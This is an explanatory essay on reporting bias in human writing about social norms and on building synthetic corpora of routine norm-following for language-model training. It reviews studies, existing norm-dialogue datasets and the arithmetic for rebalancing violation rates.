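# Synthetic Text About Ordinary Norm-Following as Training Data for Language Models

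## Why ordinary good conduct is missing from text

Suppose several thousand people queue at a large railway station on a weekday morning for tickets, coffee and the barriers. Nearly all of them join at the back and wait, but one man pushes in near the front of a line and an argument starts. By evening, a few witnesses have described him in messages to friends and one has posted about him online, but nobody has written about the people who waited.

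Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn by predicting enormous quantities of human writing. The man who pushed in may therefore appear in their training data, but the people behind him almost certainly will not. Synthetic text about ordinary norm-following is one proposed remedy. A language model writes stories, dialogues and short situations in which people routinely do what others expect of them, and developers mix this material into another model's training data. The case for this starts from the claims that human writing is skewed in this way and that models pick up the skew.

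A *social norm* is a shared expectation about how people should act in a kind of situation. The *descriptive norm* is what most people do, and the *injunctive norm* is what most people think one should do. The two agree at the station but differ on a road where most drivers go a little over the limit even though most people think one should keep to it. *Mundane norm-following* is routine compliance that those present would not find worth mentioning. A norm's *violation rate* is the share of occasions it applies to on which somebody breaks it.

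The model that writes the synthetic text is the *generator*, and the model trained on it is the *learner*. A *base model* is trained only to predict text, while an *aligned model* is trained further to give responses people approve of. Research on how models absorb the skew in human writing has used base models almost exclusively, which limits what it can show about the chatbots people use.

### People leave out what everyone expects

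*Reporting bias* is the gap between how often things happen and how often people write about them. *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) described the problem for programs that extract general facts from text. Part of its explanation is the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, which is that speakers should be as informative as the exchange requires and no more. Nobody says "I paid for the book and then I owned it", because the listener can infer the second half. Likewise, someone who says "I went to the post office" leaves out the queue, the waiting and the paying because the listener already assumes them. Fiction omits such details too, and *Learning Norms from Stories* (Frazier, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2019) notes that authors often assume readers already know the norms.

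People also write about what interests them, and wrongdoing interests them a good deal. In one study in *People are curious about immoral and morally ambiguous others*, the hours people spent watching popular films and television correlated with how immoral the protagonists were.

Text can favour the good as well as the bad. Gordon and Van Durme point out that people mention unsurprising things when they attach value to them, and some of their counts lean towards good news. "Won the race" occurs 66,011 times in their web text and "lost the race" 10,430 times, although most races have at least as many losers as winners. Rescues and large donations are newsworthy too. The conduct most likely to be missing is conduct that everyone expects and nobody much cares about, such as waiting in line.

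The counts come from a Google collection of phrase frequencies in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. Gordon and Van Durme compare them with the output of Knext, a program that parses sentences and turns them into general claims such as "a person may hug a person".

| Phrase | Occurrences in web text | Times Knext extracted the claim about a person |
|---|---|---|
| murdered | 2,843,529 | 16,890 |
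| breathed | 725,034 | 41,215 |
| hugged | 610,040 | 11,453 |
| was late | 368,922 | 31,168 |
| was on time | 23,997 | 14 |

Murder appears in the web text nearly four times as often as breathing. Counts from the Knext extraction program reverse the order, partly because the program discards any claim about murder that lacks a victim. Official statistics recorded 101,474 motorcycle crashes and 83 plane crashes in the United States in 2006, yet plane crashes appear in the web text more than twice as often as motorcycle crashes.

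Lateness is the one entry that comes close to a social norm. "Was late" appears about fifteen times as often as "was on time" in the web text, and more than two thousand times as often among Knext's claims about persons. If people are on time at least half the time, which seems a safe assumption, the distortion in the web counts is at least fifteenfold. But that figure is uncertain, because nobody measured how punctual people were. The string "was late" also matches "it was late", which describes the hour rather than anyone's conduct. And writers usually describe a punctual person in other words, such as "she arrived at nine", which the count for "was on time" misses. Knext's restriction to persons removes some of this noise, but Gordon and Van Durme warn that its filters distort the frequencies further. They claimed only to show that the bias exists. They didn't have the real-world frequencies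 for a wide range of events that they would have needed to measure its extent.

### What language models pick up

A program like Knext reproduces the distortion directly, because it counts what is on the page. A neural language model generalises across contexts and might do better. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, tested this on BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They used published US statistics to estimate how often people perform or undergo various actions in a lifetime. They then compared these frequencies with each model's scores for verbs in templates such as "The person is ...", using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence was 2.94 for the raw web counts, 3.08 for RoBERTa, and 3.77 for both BERT and GPT-2, so all three models were further from the real frequencies than the text was. The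 models did better than the counts on some frequent actions, such as blinking and eating, but exaggerated rare ones such as dying. RoBERTa overestimated how often people are murdered or arrested.

In an example about conduct, they asked several models to continue a story in which a man receives a parking ticket. An early GPT model had him pay it. The largest GPT-2 model, using the same method of choosing words, had him arrested and charged.

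Much of the later work studied colour, where the truth is easy to establish. In *The World of an Octopus*, Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues (2021) asked crowdworkers to rate how often each of 521 common objects appears in each of eleven colours, and converted the ratings into a probability distribution for each object. They compared these distributions with how often each colour word comes directly before the object's name in text, and with the probability a model gives each colour in sentences such as "Most bananas are ...". In Google's corpus of books, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana". People mention a colour less often when it is obvious. Objects with one typical colour, such as carrots, had a colour word in front of them in 5.6 percent of mentions on average, against 20.3 percent for objects that come in any colour, such as shirts and cars. The models'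 distributions matched the text more closely than they matched the human ratings.

In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) ran the colour test on models of up to 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), several hundred times the size of the earlier ones. Picking the most common colour in the book counts gives the right answer for 36.3 percent of objects, and RoBERTa, the best of the older models, reached 37.6 percent. The largest GPT-3 reached 63.1 percent and Google's PaLM 64.9, each with five worked examples in the prompt. Both passed 80 percent on single-colour objects, where reporting bias should have the strongest effect. Across the four sizes of GPT-3, the correlation with human judgement rose from 0.25 to 0.62, while the correlation with the book counts rose from 0.42 to 0.57 and then fell slightly at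 the largest size.

This is evidence that scale can undo a reporting bias, at least a simple one. Liu and colleagues caution that the book counts only approximate the models' training text, and that two-word counts may miss longer passages that give a banana's usual colour. They also note that, because the prompt asked about "most" bananas, the larger models may have learned how writers use "most", a word that seldom appears beside unusual cases. This last possibility matters for conduct because a model that correctly says what is typical when asked may still write about the untypical when nobody asks.

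Events are closer to conduct than colours are. *Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) tested five base models on pairs of sentences, one plausible and one with the roles swapped. Each sentence's score was roughly the sum of the log-probabilities of its words, and a model passed if the plausible version scored higher. When the swapped version was impossible (a laptop buys a teacher), the models passed 93 to 98 percent of the time. When it was merely unlikely (a boy tutors his nanny), they passed 74 to 84 percent of the time, while human ratings were correct 95 percent of the time. Three of the five models scored a child scolding the principal higher than a principal scolding the child.

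Kauf and colleagues offer reporting bias as one explanation. People write about unlikely events because they are unlikely, so these events appear in training text about as often as likely ones, whereas impossible events hardly appear at all. Another explanation they discuss is that verbs such as "buy" require a living subject, and a model can learn this from word patterns without learning what usually happens.

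Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, have since found the same gap in 35 base models, including versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2, and added another cause. They compared an odd but possible sentence, in which an explorer gives a car a parking ticket, with an impossible one, in which a brake does. Of the two words, only "brake" is related to cars. Every model performed at or below chance on pairs like this. In a separate family of models, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, neither larger size nor more training improved performance on them. So the models rely on whether words belong to the same topic, which probably causes some of the errors that look like reporting bias. Both teams excluded aligned models because they wanted to know what prediction alone teaches. Their results don't apply directly to chatbots or to the far larger models of 2026.

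### From bananas to queues

Nearly everything above concerns physical facts or who does what to whom. Does it hold for norms?

Text should arguably teach norms better than it teaches colours, because people often complain when norms are broken. Gordon and Van Durme observe that expressions of surprise reveal what people expected. Somebody who writes "I hadn't slept in days" implies that people normally sleep daily. An angry post about a queue-jumper likewise implies that there was a queue, that the others were waiting in it, and that pushing in is wrong. Text can therefore contain plenty of evidence of a rule even when it doesn't mention people following it. Models may not be able to use this evidence, however. When Shwartz and Choi added statements of thwarted expectation to the evidence their models used to choose the likelier outcome of an event, accuracy usually fell, because the models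 handled negation badly. Those models date from 2018 and 2019, so the result may not hold for current ones.

The complaint, however, conveys mostly the injunctive norm. It leaves open whether one person in twenty pushes in or one in two thousand. The colour test was mainly about an object's most common colour, and the equivalent question about conduct, whether most people wait their turn, is presumably easy for any large model. A violation rate is harder to recover because it is a quantity and varies with the place, the norm and who is watching. Colours are also unusually easy to learn. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) explain in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* that black looks much the same on a shoe as on a horse, while "before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike. Norm-following seems more like the "before" examples, since waiting your turn at a bakery and waiting it in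 a meeting have little in common on the surface.

The closest thing to a direct measurement comes from a psychology study, *Morality in everyday life* (Hofmann, Wisneski and colleagues, 2014), which followed 1,252 adults in the United States and Canada. Five times a day for three days, participants were prompted by phone to report whether they had committed, received, witnessed or heard about a moral or immoral act in the past hour. About 29 percent of the 13,240 responses included such an act, and *Using Smartphones to Track Our Everyday Moral Judgments* (2014), a news report on the study, says these were split roughly evenly between moral and immoral. According to *Some good news about everyday moral life*, a summary written for a moral psychology blog, participants committed and received more moral acts than immoral ones but heard about roughly twice as many immoral acts as moral ones.

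This is the predicted asymmetry, this time in conduct, but it is fairly modest, and self-report probably inflates it because people tend to judge their own behaviour generously. The psychologist Jesse Graham, in a commentary that Pacific Standard quoted, described moral life as largely a matter of noting one's own good deeds and gossiping about other people's bad ones. A more basic limit is that the study recorded only acts that struck somebody as moral or immoral. Waiting in a queue strikes nobody as either, so if it appears at all, it is among the 71 percent of responses with nothing to report.

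In *Gossip and reputation in everyday life* (Dores Cruz, Thielmann and colleagues, 2021), 309 Dutch adults logged what they said or heard about absent people over ten days. Of 5,284 reports, 14.8 percent concerned somebody breaking a social norm or rule. Negative gossip made up 35.9 percent, positive 32.6 and neutral 31.5. Most of the reports were therefore not about broken norms, but this doesn't refute the reporting-bias argument, which depends on how much more likely people are to mention a broken norm than a kept one. If people break norms on one occasion in a hundred, 14.8 percent would still be a large over-representation. The survey had no question about kept norms, so it can't settle the matter. Most of the gossip was also spoken face to face and would never reach a training set.

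Broken norms make people want to talk. In *Direct and indirect punishment of norm violations in daily life*, a diary study with 1,236 daily assessments, people felt more inclined to gossip about offenders (an average rating of 2.82) than to confront them verbally (2.45) or physically (2.13). The study measured inclinations and did not count what people went on to say or write.

Kauf and colleagues attribute the models' errors to reporting bias, but in the same article they also cite research finding that most sentences describe prototypical events. Novels and blogs are full of people who sit down, pay and say thank you in passages about something else. Text could consist mostly of such moments and still contain broken norms at many times their real rate. Ordinary good conduct may therefore be common as background, in which case "missing" is too strong a word for it.

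Researchers have measured reporting bias for crashes and colours, and have shown that smaller language models pick it up. For conduct, they have measured only that people hear about others' immoral acts twice as often as their moral ones, and that the counts of two phrases about punctuality are lopsided. The rest is inference by analogy: that kept norms are heavily under-represented in training text, that models consequently overestimate how often people break them, and that large models don't correct for this, although they did for bananas. None of these studies takes a single norm with an observed violation rate and compares that rate with how often a training corpus shows people breaking the norm rather than keeping it.

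## What a corpus of routine compliance contains and how it is made

A scene counts as mundane norm-following if a social norm applies, a character who could break the norm keeps it, and nobody present would think that worth mentioning afterwards. A broader rule, such as "people behaving well", would also include the rescues and large donations that already make the news.

A story about following a norm needs a character who could break it. Kravtchenko and Demberg (2022), in *Informationally redundant utterances elicit pragmatic inferences*, needed the same condition when they wrote stories about everyday activities for a reading experiment. Paying at a grocery store meets this condition because a shopper can leave without paying, but using a racket to play tennis doesn't, because there is hardly any other way to play.

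Whether people remark on an act depends on what they are used to. Where most drivers speed a little, passengers remark on the one who doesn't. Compliance is therefore routine only where most people comply, so that the descriptive and injunctive norms agree. A corpus of routine compliance won't cover norms that people mostly break.

### Cases that test the definition

The corpus excludes a scene in which someone follows a norm by handing in a lost wallet, because the owner will probably tell the story that evening. Returning a wallet can still qualify if, for example, a colleague slides it across the table to someone who forgot it at the end of lunch, since no one will retell that.

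A breach followed by an apology is harder to count. *NORMDIAL* (Li, Subramanian and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a norm that people should apologise at once if they disturb somebody, and give that person a chance to say whether they are hurt. In the accompanying scene, a young man called Dawei bumps into an American visitor on the street. He breaks one norm by accident and keeps another by apologising, so it is sensible to count each norm separately and record one breach and one case of compliance. Dawei's repeated apologies and questions probably aren't mundane, though a muttered "sorry" on a crowded train would be. Every scene that shows the apology norm being kept also adds a breach, or at least a mishap, to the corpus, because there must be something to apologise for.

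When a narrator admires a character's honesty for paying at the till, readers take the remark as evidence that this routine act is unusual for her. In one of Kravtchenko and Demberg's experiments, 700 people read short stories. In one story, someone reports that John has come back from the grocery store and adds "He paid the cashier!" Readers concluded that John doesn't usually pay. They were far less likely to conclude this when the remark ended in a full stop instead of an exclamation mark.

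Chi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Hey, guess what*, ran a similar test on 575 people with many more events and much shorter dialogues. Readers took a typical act to be less usual for the person who did it when the speaker introduced it with "And hey, guess what", and more usual when the speaker simply mentioned it. (Kravtchenko and Demberg had found some suspicion even after a plain mention, possibly because their longer stories described the characters' habits.) The emphasis had a stronger effect when the conclusion reflected badly on the person, for example that she thanks her boss without meaning it. This applies to most cases of following a norm, since anyone who usually breaks the norm looks bad. So a narrator who applauds compliance may leave readers thinking that it is rare. Neither study tested whether a language model would pick up the same hint from its training text.

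Compliance can also go unmentioned. If a story reads "She bought stamps on the way home", the character almost certainly waited her turn and paid. Readers supply these steps themselves, and Kravtchenko and Demberg cite earlier work in which people recalling such stories had trouble separating the steps they had read from the ones they had filled in. Human writing is already full of such sentences, so if they counted, there would be no gap to fill. The definition must therefore require both that the character kept the norm and that some words in the passage show it.

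Writers leave out routine compliance for good reason, and a story that spells it out sounds odd. But Kravtchenko and Demberg note that writers do mention predictable steps when they need to say when something else happened, as in "After she entered the restaurant, she ...". A subordinate clause like this is a natural place to mention that someone followed a norm.

### One scene written twice

Text about a norm differs from text in which somebody happens to keep one. Etiquette guides, advice columns, complaints, and stories whose point is that a character did the right thing are all about norms, and they convey the injunctive norm. A single scene in which somebody keeps a norm while doing something else conveys very little, but thousands of such scenes together provide information about how often people comply, which is the descriptive norm. In the first version of this short scene, the narrator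 announces the norms.

> Dana reached the pharmacy at ten past six and saw five people in line. She was in a hurry, but she knew that pushing in would be unfair, so she walked to the back and waited patiently. The man in front smiled at her good manners. At the counter she paid for her prescription, as every honest customer should.

In the second version, Dana merely keeps them.

> Dana reached the pharmacy at ten past six. From the back of the line she could see that the honey cough drops were gone again, and she was still trying to remember the name of the other kind when the pharmacist asked for her date of birth. On the bus home she wrote her sister's new number on the receipt.

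Dana does the same things in both versions. The second mentions her place in the queue in half a dozen words and indicates the payment only through a receipt. The first states two rules and, if models respond as human readers do, raises a doubt about whether the pharmacy's other customers pay. The first is also much easier to process automatically, because a search for "waited" or "paid" finds both acts there and neither in the second. A builder who wants incidental compliance will therefore have trouble finding, counting and filtering for it.

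### NormDial, stage by stage

The way Li and colleagues built the NormDial corpus shows how far existing methods are from producing the second kind of scene. The corpus contains 4,231 two-person dialogues in Chinese and English, with 29,550 turns in total, or about seven per dialogue. ChatGPT wrote the text, and people checked samples or whole batches at every stage.

Li and colleagues started with norms from the Linguistic Data Consortium, an organisation that distributes language data. It had defined ten categories of conversational norm for Chinese culture: apologies, compliments, responses to compliments, condolences, criticism, greetings, leave-taking, persuasion, requests and thanks. Each category had five norms. Li and colleagues gave these to ChatGPT as examples and had it write more. They then had it give the American equivalent of each Chinese norm, or describe how American practice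 differs. Native speakers with at least ten years' experience of each culture corrected the results and removed norms that were wrong, vague, in the wrong category or not specific to the culture. That left 133 Chinese norms and 134 American ones.

This first stage excludes much of what a corpus of mundane conduct needs. ChatGPT's instructions for the Chinese list were to avoid generic moral or conversational norms, and a human check removed any that got through. Waiting one's turn to speak and answering a greeting are generic, as is most of what people do without comment.

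ChatGPT next received a norm and listed ten brief scenarios for it, each giving a relationship and a place, such as strangers on the street or a waiter and customers in a restaurant. It then expanded each scenario into a situation with names and circumstances. Dawei's entry began as a young man and a woman on the street and ended with a lost visitor from New York who speaks little Chinese and is looking for a friend.

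Three annotators checked whether 218 of these situations involved the norm. For Chinese norms, 98 percent of the situations meant to show adherence and all of those meant to show violation involved the norm. For American norms, the figures were 90 and 74 percent. Li and colleagues' final version leaves out the situations that did not involve their norm.

For each situation, ChatGPT then wrote a dialogue in which the speakers either follow the norm or break it. Li and colleagues compared these with dialogues ChatGPT wrote from the norm alone, measuring variety by the share of distinct word sequences. Elaborating the situation first made the dialogues considerably more varied in both languages, presumably because ten scenarios provide ten starting points instead of one.

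In the last stage, ChatGPT summarised the norm as a short action, named the character who should perform it, and labelled each turn as adhering to the norm, violating it or not relevant, with a brief explanation. Two annotators corrected the labels for 200 dialogues in each language.

| | Adherence, Chinese | Adherence, English | Violation, Chinese | Violation, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ChatGPT's labels that were right (precision) | 78.4% | 77.0% | 53.6% | 51.2% |
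| Share of the true cases it found (recall) | 84.3% | 89.7% | 85.6% | 98.8% |

Nearly half the turns that ChatGPT marked as violations were not violations. Many only led up to a later violation. Dividing recall by precision shows that ChatGPT marked about 1.6 times as many violations as there were in the Chinese sample and 1.9 times as many in the English one, while it overcounted adherence by 8 and 16 percent. A violation rate estimated from the raw labels would therefore be much too high. This kind of error matters a great deal for a corpus whose purpose is to get a rate right, although a current model would probably label more accurately than the ChatGPT of 2023.

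NormDial would not be a corpus of incidental compliance even if its labels were perfect. Dana's trip to the pharmacy would score badly on two of the criteria that Li and colleagues had people use to rate the dialogues: whether the main topic matched the norm, and a scale on which the worst score was "generic and dull."

### Conflict first, norms afterwards

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Wu and Goldwasser, 2026) objects that NormDial's top-down method, which negates a norm and then asks for a scene to match, can make the violations contrived. Wu and Goldwasser's own corpus, NormHint, starts with the characters instead. ChatGPT first invents a pair of them, with ages, personalities, a relationship drawn from more than twenty types and a degree of closeness. It then invents a conflict plausible for those two, such as a parent and child arguing about chores. Wu and Goldwasser filter out generic topics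 and near-duplicates before generating any dialogue.

The model writes the conversation following instructions on how it should develop, such as starting cautiously and escalating as the speakers overstep boundaries. Wu and Goldwasser added these instructions because the conversations were too optimistic without them. The model searches for broken norms only after finishing the dialogue. Human checkers judged 82 percent of a sample of its findings valid. Finally, the model rewords the first offending remark and continues the conversation from there, producing a calmer version of each quarrel.

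Writing a scene first and identifying its norms afterward is the right order for mundane conduct, because the characters can then follow norms that nobody had in mind when the scene began. But NormHint uses this order only for conflicts and looks only for violations. Its calmer continuations come closest to routine compliance, and they still start from a dispute.

Two other corpora deal with repair. *RENOVI* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2024) combines 512 Chinese dialogues written by people with 8,746 written by ChatGPT, to train and test models on four tasks: detecting a violation, judging how much harm it does, rewording it and explaining the change. About one in seven utterances in the human dialogues are labelled as violations, compared with more than one in four in ChatGPT's. ChatGPT may write ruder people, but it also labelled its own dialogues, and if it overcounted Chinese violations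 as badly as it did for NormDial, that would account for much of the difference.

Zhan and colleagues also noticed that criticism made up 24 percent of the norms in the synthetic dialogues, more than twice its share in the human ones. They took this as a sign that builders can use synthetic data to adjust a distribution on purpose. This is a small-scale version of rebalancing, applied to the mix of norm categories without real-world frequencies as a target. The synthetic dialogues were more useful as a supplement to human ones than as a replacement. A RoBERTa classifier trained to identify norm categories had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 51.8 out of 100 with the human dialogues, 39.6 with the synthetic ones and 60.6 with both.

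*NormGenesis* (Hong, Choi and Kim, 2025) treats a breach followed by an apology as a separate category. Its corpus covers English, Chinese and Korean, with 120 norms for each language. Each language has 1,200 dialogues in which people keep a norm, 1,200 in which they break one, and 1,200 in which they break one and then repair the damage. GPT-4.1 revised each situation using a few examples that experts had corrected, then wrote the dialogues. An apology appears in 98.7 percent of the English repair dialogues, but the most common order of steps differs by language. English speakers most often explain, apologise and then offer to make up for it, Chinese speakers apologise before explaining, and Korean speakers begin by showing empathy. Each of these patterns accounts for only about a third of its language's dialogues, and all of them describe what GPT-4.1 wrote, which may differ from what real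 speakers do.

### Goofus, Gallant and other forerunners

Writers were setting good conduct beside bad long before synthetic text existed. In the comic strip *Goofus and Gallant*, which dates from 1940 and appears in the American children's magazine *Highlights*, Gallant always behaves properly and Goofus never does. Frazier and colleagues took 1,387 sentences from strips published between 1995 and 2017, replaced the two names with pronouns, and labelled each sentence by which boy was acting, so no one had to judge the conduct itself. A BERT classifier trained on half the sentences labelled 90.8 percent of the other half correctly. Twenty human participants agreed with the strip 81.8 percent of the time.

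To test the classifier on other material, Frazier and colleagues had crowdworkers label plot points from a 1920s handbook for fiction writers and sentences from science-fiction summaries as normative or not. They told the workers to consider whether the behaviour would be surprising in its context. Surprise depends on what people usually do, whereas Goofus and Gallant illustrate what children ought to do. The two often coincide, but one can't substitute for the other in a corpus meant to restore frequencies.

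A follow-up, *Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models* (2020), moved from recognising descriptions of bad conduct to generating fewer of them. One collection it describes, ROCStories, has 52,666 five-sentence stories, often about everyday life. Such stories probably contain a good deal of incidental compliance.

*Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020) is the largest of these human-written sets built around norms. Crowdworkers chose a norm from a list and wrote seven sentences: the norm, a situation, the character's intention, a moral action that achieves it, an immoral action that also achieves it, and a consequence for each action. They had to avoid loaded words such as "steal". In one story, James wants to tire out his border collie. In the moral version, he walks her on her leash for an hour, and at home she flops on the floor. In the immoral version,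 he lets her off the leash and she jumps on a pedestrian.

Without the norm and the immoral half, James's story is close to mundane norm-following. Cutting all 12,000 stories in the same way would be an easy way to start a corpus. But most of them have less suitable endings than James's, which leaves him with an exhausted dog. Emelin and colleagues found that the writers tended to reward moral actions and punish immoral ones, so consistently that a classifier given only the action and its consequence could tell the two apart 98 to 99 percent of the time. Most people who keep a dog on a leash get nothing for it. The stories would give a model examples of compliance in ordinary settings, but with something pleasant following it much too regularly.

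### What the existing collections are for

| Corpus | Made by | Size | Broken norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goofus and Gallant | Frazier and colleagues | 1,387 sentences | everything Goofus does |
| Moral Stories | Emelin and colleagues | 12,000 stories | one of the two actions in every story |
| NormDial | Li and colleagues | 4,231 dialogues | probably a little under half of the dialogues |
| ReNoVi | Zhan and colleagues | 9,258 dialogues | two to three per dialogue on average |
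| NormGenesis | Hong and colleagues | 10,800 dialogues | two thirds of the dialogues |
| NormHint | Wu and Goldwasser | 1,743 dialogues | about three per dialogue on average |

The figure for NormDial is inferred from a comparison by Hong and colleagues, which used 2,381 of its norm-adherent dialogues, or 56 percent of all the dialogues in NormDial. They may not have used every norm-adherent dialogue.

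These proportions suit a detector, which needs many examples of both kinds of conduct, but they misrepresent how people behave. If one person in two hundred pushes into a queue, a corpus where half the scenes show someone doing so exaggerates the problem a hundredfold. Adding all of such a corpus to a model's training data could easily make the distortion worse.

The benefit to detectors is sometimes small, too. Wu and Goldwasser tested theirs on 1,096 moments in the sitcom *Friends* in which one character's remark upsets another. A Llama model recognised 16.33 percent of these as violations without extra training and 17.52 percent after training on NormHint, a gain of about 13 moments. Training on NormDial lowered the figure to 15.10 percent.

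Hong and colleagues come closest to training on compliance alone. They trained chat models only on dialogues in which people follow norms, then had native Chinese speakers compare the models' replies blind. The speakers preferred the model trained on NormGenesis 77 percent of the time, the one trained on NormDial 18 percent and the one trained on neither 5 percent. So a modest amount of synthetic norm-following dialogue can change how a model talks. But the test measured which replies people liked, and a model can become more tactful without getting better at estimating how often people jump queues.

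Nobody appears to have published a corpus built specifically to correct reporting bias about human conduct. Kauf and colleagues mention adding data as one possible way to correct the bias for events in general, but they didn't try it. The closest work is *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), in which Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on varying amounts of text about AI systems, some of it synthetic. They did this because they suspected that mostly negative descriptions of AI might teach models to behave badly.

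Someone building such a corpus could take most of the method from existing pipelines. NormHint's sequence of steps would work if the scenes began with errands and work shifts instead of conflicts, and if the later step searched for norms that someone had followed. The share of scenes in which someone breaks a norm would have to come from measured violation rates, since none of these pipelines produces that figure.

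Checking that a kept norm was unremarkable is the harder part, because at any useful scale a model would have to do it. Chi and colleagues tested a similar ability by asking people and models how likely various follow-up events were, such as whether someone thanking their boss means it or is in tears. They scored 28 combinations of model and method on agreement with the majority view of three people, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Only GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched on scored above 0.4 on both the typical events and the unusual ones, at 0.43 and 0.51. A filter with that level of agreement would let through many scenes that people find odd and throw out many that they find ordinary.

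## The arithmetic of rebalancing

Two quantities depend on an argument with four premises: how many scenes of norm-following such a corpus would need, and how often someone in them should break a norm.

1. Writers describe broken norms out of proportion to how often people break them.
2. A learner picks up the violation rate in its training text.
3. Adding scenes of compliance lowers that rate.
4. The lower rate brings the learner closer to the truth about people.

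Adding examples of compliance necessarily lowers the rate of violations, provided the generator's characters behave better than the people in existing text. The other premises are claims about writers and learners that could be false, and the arithmetic helps show how much an error in them would matter.

For example, observation of everyday life suggests that people don't meet about 21 percent of small requests, such as to pass the salt or hold a bag. For simplicity, every unmet request counts here as a broken norm, although some people have a good excuse for not helping.

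### Over-reporting multiplies the odds

Suppose people make 1,000 small requests, of which 790 are met and 210 are unmet. Suppose also that writers mention 10 percent of the met requests and 56 percent of the unmet ones. The resulting text contains 79 met requests and about 118 unmet ones, so about 60 percent of the requests in it are unmet.

Let *v* be the true violation rate, *t* the rate in text, and *k* the number of times likelier people are to write up a violation than an act of compliance. Violations then appear in text in proportion to *kv*, and compliance in proportion to 1 − *v*. This gives

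*t* = *kv* / (*kv* + 1 − *v*), or equivalently *t* / (1 − *t*) = *k* × *v* / (1 − *v*).

In the second form, over-reporting multiplies the odds of a violation by *k*. The true odds are 21 to 79, or about 0.27. Multiplying them by 5.6 gives odds of 1.5, or a rate of 60 percent.

The value 5.6 is invented. The phrase counts for lateness suggest a loose lower bound of about 15, and the phone survey of moral and immoral acts suggests one of about 2, but neither concerns requests.

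For a given *k*, over-reporting most distorts the picture of what is normal when violations are already fairly common. If one person in 200 pushes into a queue, a *k* of 5.6 raises the rate in text to 2.7 percent. That is more than five times too high, but a model that learned this rate would still predict that people wait their turn. The failure rate for small requests rises less than threefold, yet a model that learned it would predict that most requests fail. With this *k*, any norm that people break more than about 15 percent of the time appears in text to be broken more than half the time.

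### Do learners copy the rate?

A model that predicted text perfectly would reproduce the text's skew. Wagner and Abend (2025) point out in *Express Your Doubts* that a language model's probabilities match the probabilities of events only if its training data consist of faithful reports of those events at their true frequencies. If a model predicted the text in the example perfectly, 60 percent of the requests in its story continuations would fail.

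Training might conceivably filter out the skew, since models often prefer correct answers to wrong ones that appear equally often. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested this by training small models on mathematical problems that each appeared once with the right answer and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters assigned 59 percent of the probability to the right answers, which made up half the text. When the errors all followed one false rule, the right answers got between 44 and 49 percent at every model size, and differences in length explained most of the shortfall. Models did somewhat favor the right answers over another kind of false rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication. The parallel is loose, because a story about a refusal isn't an error. But over-reporting pushes many stories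 in the same direction, so it seems closer to the single false rule than to random mistakes.

*How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence from a larger language model, OLMo, whose developers published its training text. The paper compared how often the text mentions men and women alongside 220 occupations with how often the model does. The text under-represented women relative to US labour statistics, and the base model under-represented them further. On a measure that is zero when men and women appear equally often, the text scored 0.25 and the base model 0.35.

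Two versions with further training scored 0.21 and 0.25, and the second over-represented women in most occupations. A comparatively small amount of later training changed the pattern substantially. But part of the difference may come from the prompts, because Thaler and colleagues had the base model complete sentences and had the other two answer questions.

That difference matters for conduct as well. Wagner and Abend distinguish between continuing a text, predicting an outcome and stating a probability. Suppose a model has learned that 21 percent of small requests go unmet. In the stories it writes, about a fifth of such requests should fail. If someone asks what will happen to a particular request, its best guess should always be that the other person will help. If someone asks for the rate, it should answer 21 percent. Rebalancing directly affects the stories, but its effect on the answers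 is less certain. Large models can already identify what is typical in some cases, as they did for the colours of objects.

### How much compliance to add

Let *g* be the violation rate in the generator's scenes, and *m* the synthetic share of all the small-request scenes in the training text. The combined rate is then

*r* = (1 − *m*) × *t* + *m* × *g*.

Setting *r* to the true rate *v* and solving for the synthetic share gives *m* = (*t* − *v*) / (*t* − *g*). If the generator's characters leave 2 percent of requests unmet, *m* is 0.39 / 0.58, or about 0.67, which is roughly two synthetic scenes for every existing one. This share covers only scenes with small requests, which may be a tiny part of the whole training text.

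| Rate the designer assumes for the generator | Generator's actual rate | Synthetic share | Combined rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 0.67 | 21% |
| 10% | 10% | 0.78 | 21% |
| 21% | 21% | 1.00 | 21% |
| 10% | 2% | 0.78 | 15% |
| 2% | 10% | 0.67 | 26% |

If a generator depicted norm violations at exactly the real-life rate, the full corpus would reach that rate only if the synthetic scenes replaced all the existing ones. At a synthetic share of 0.67, the rate would fall only to 34 percent. Scenes of unrealistically good conduct reduce the skew faster, so the corpus that corrects it with the least added text also gives a misleading picture of life when read by itself.

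The target must also lie between the generator's rate and the rate in the text being rebalanced. No amount of text from a generator whose characters push in 2 percent of the time can bring the rate for queues down to half a percent. The existing collections in which people break norms in about half the scenes wouldn't do much for small requests either.

Overshoot happens when the generator's characters comply more often than the designer thinks. A designer who assumes a violation rate of 10 percent when the actual rate is 2 percent will add too many scenes and end up with an overall rate of about 15 percent. The designer can avoid this by counting violations in the generator's output, but the count needs an accurate labeller. If the labeller mistakes 8 in every 100 kept norms for broken ones, a generator with a true violation rate of 2 percent will appear to have a rate of nearly 10 percent.

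An overshoot of 6 percentage points is much smaller than the original error of 39. Even replacing all the existing scenes would leave the rate only 19 points too low. So for small requests, if the 21 percent is right and *k* is anywhere near 5.6, a rough estimate of the generator's rate would be good enough to improve the average. But if *k* were 1, existing text would already show the true rate, and adding two synthetic scenes for every existing one would distort it from the correct 21 percent to about 8 percent.

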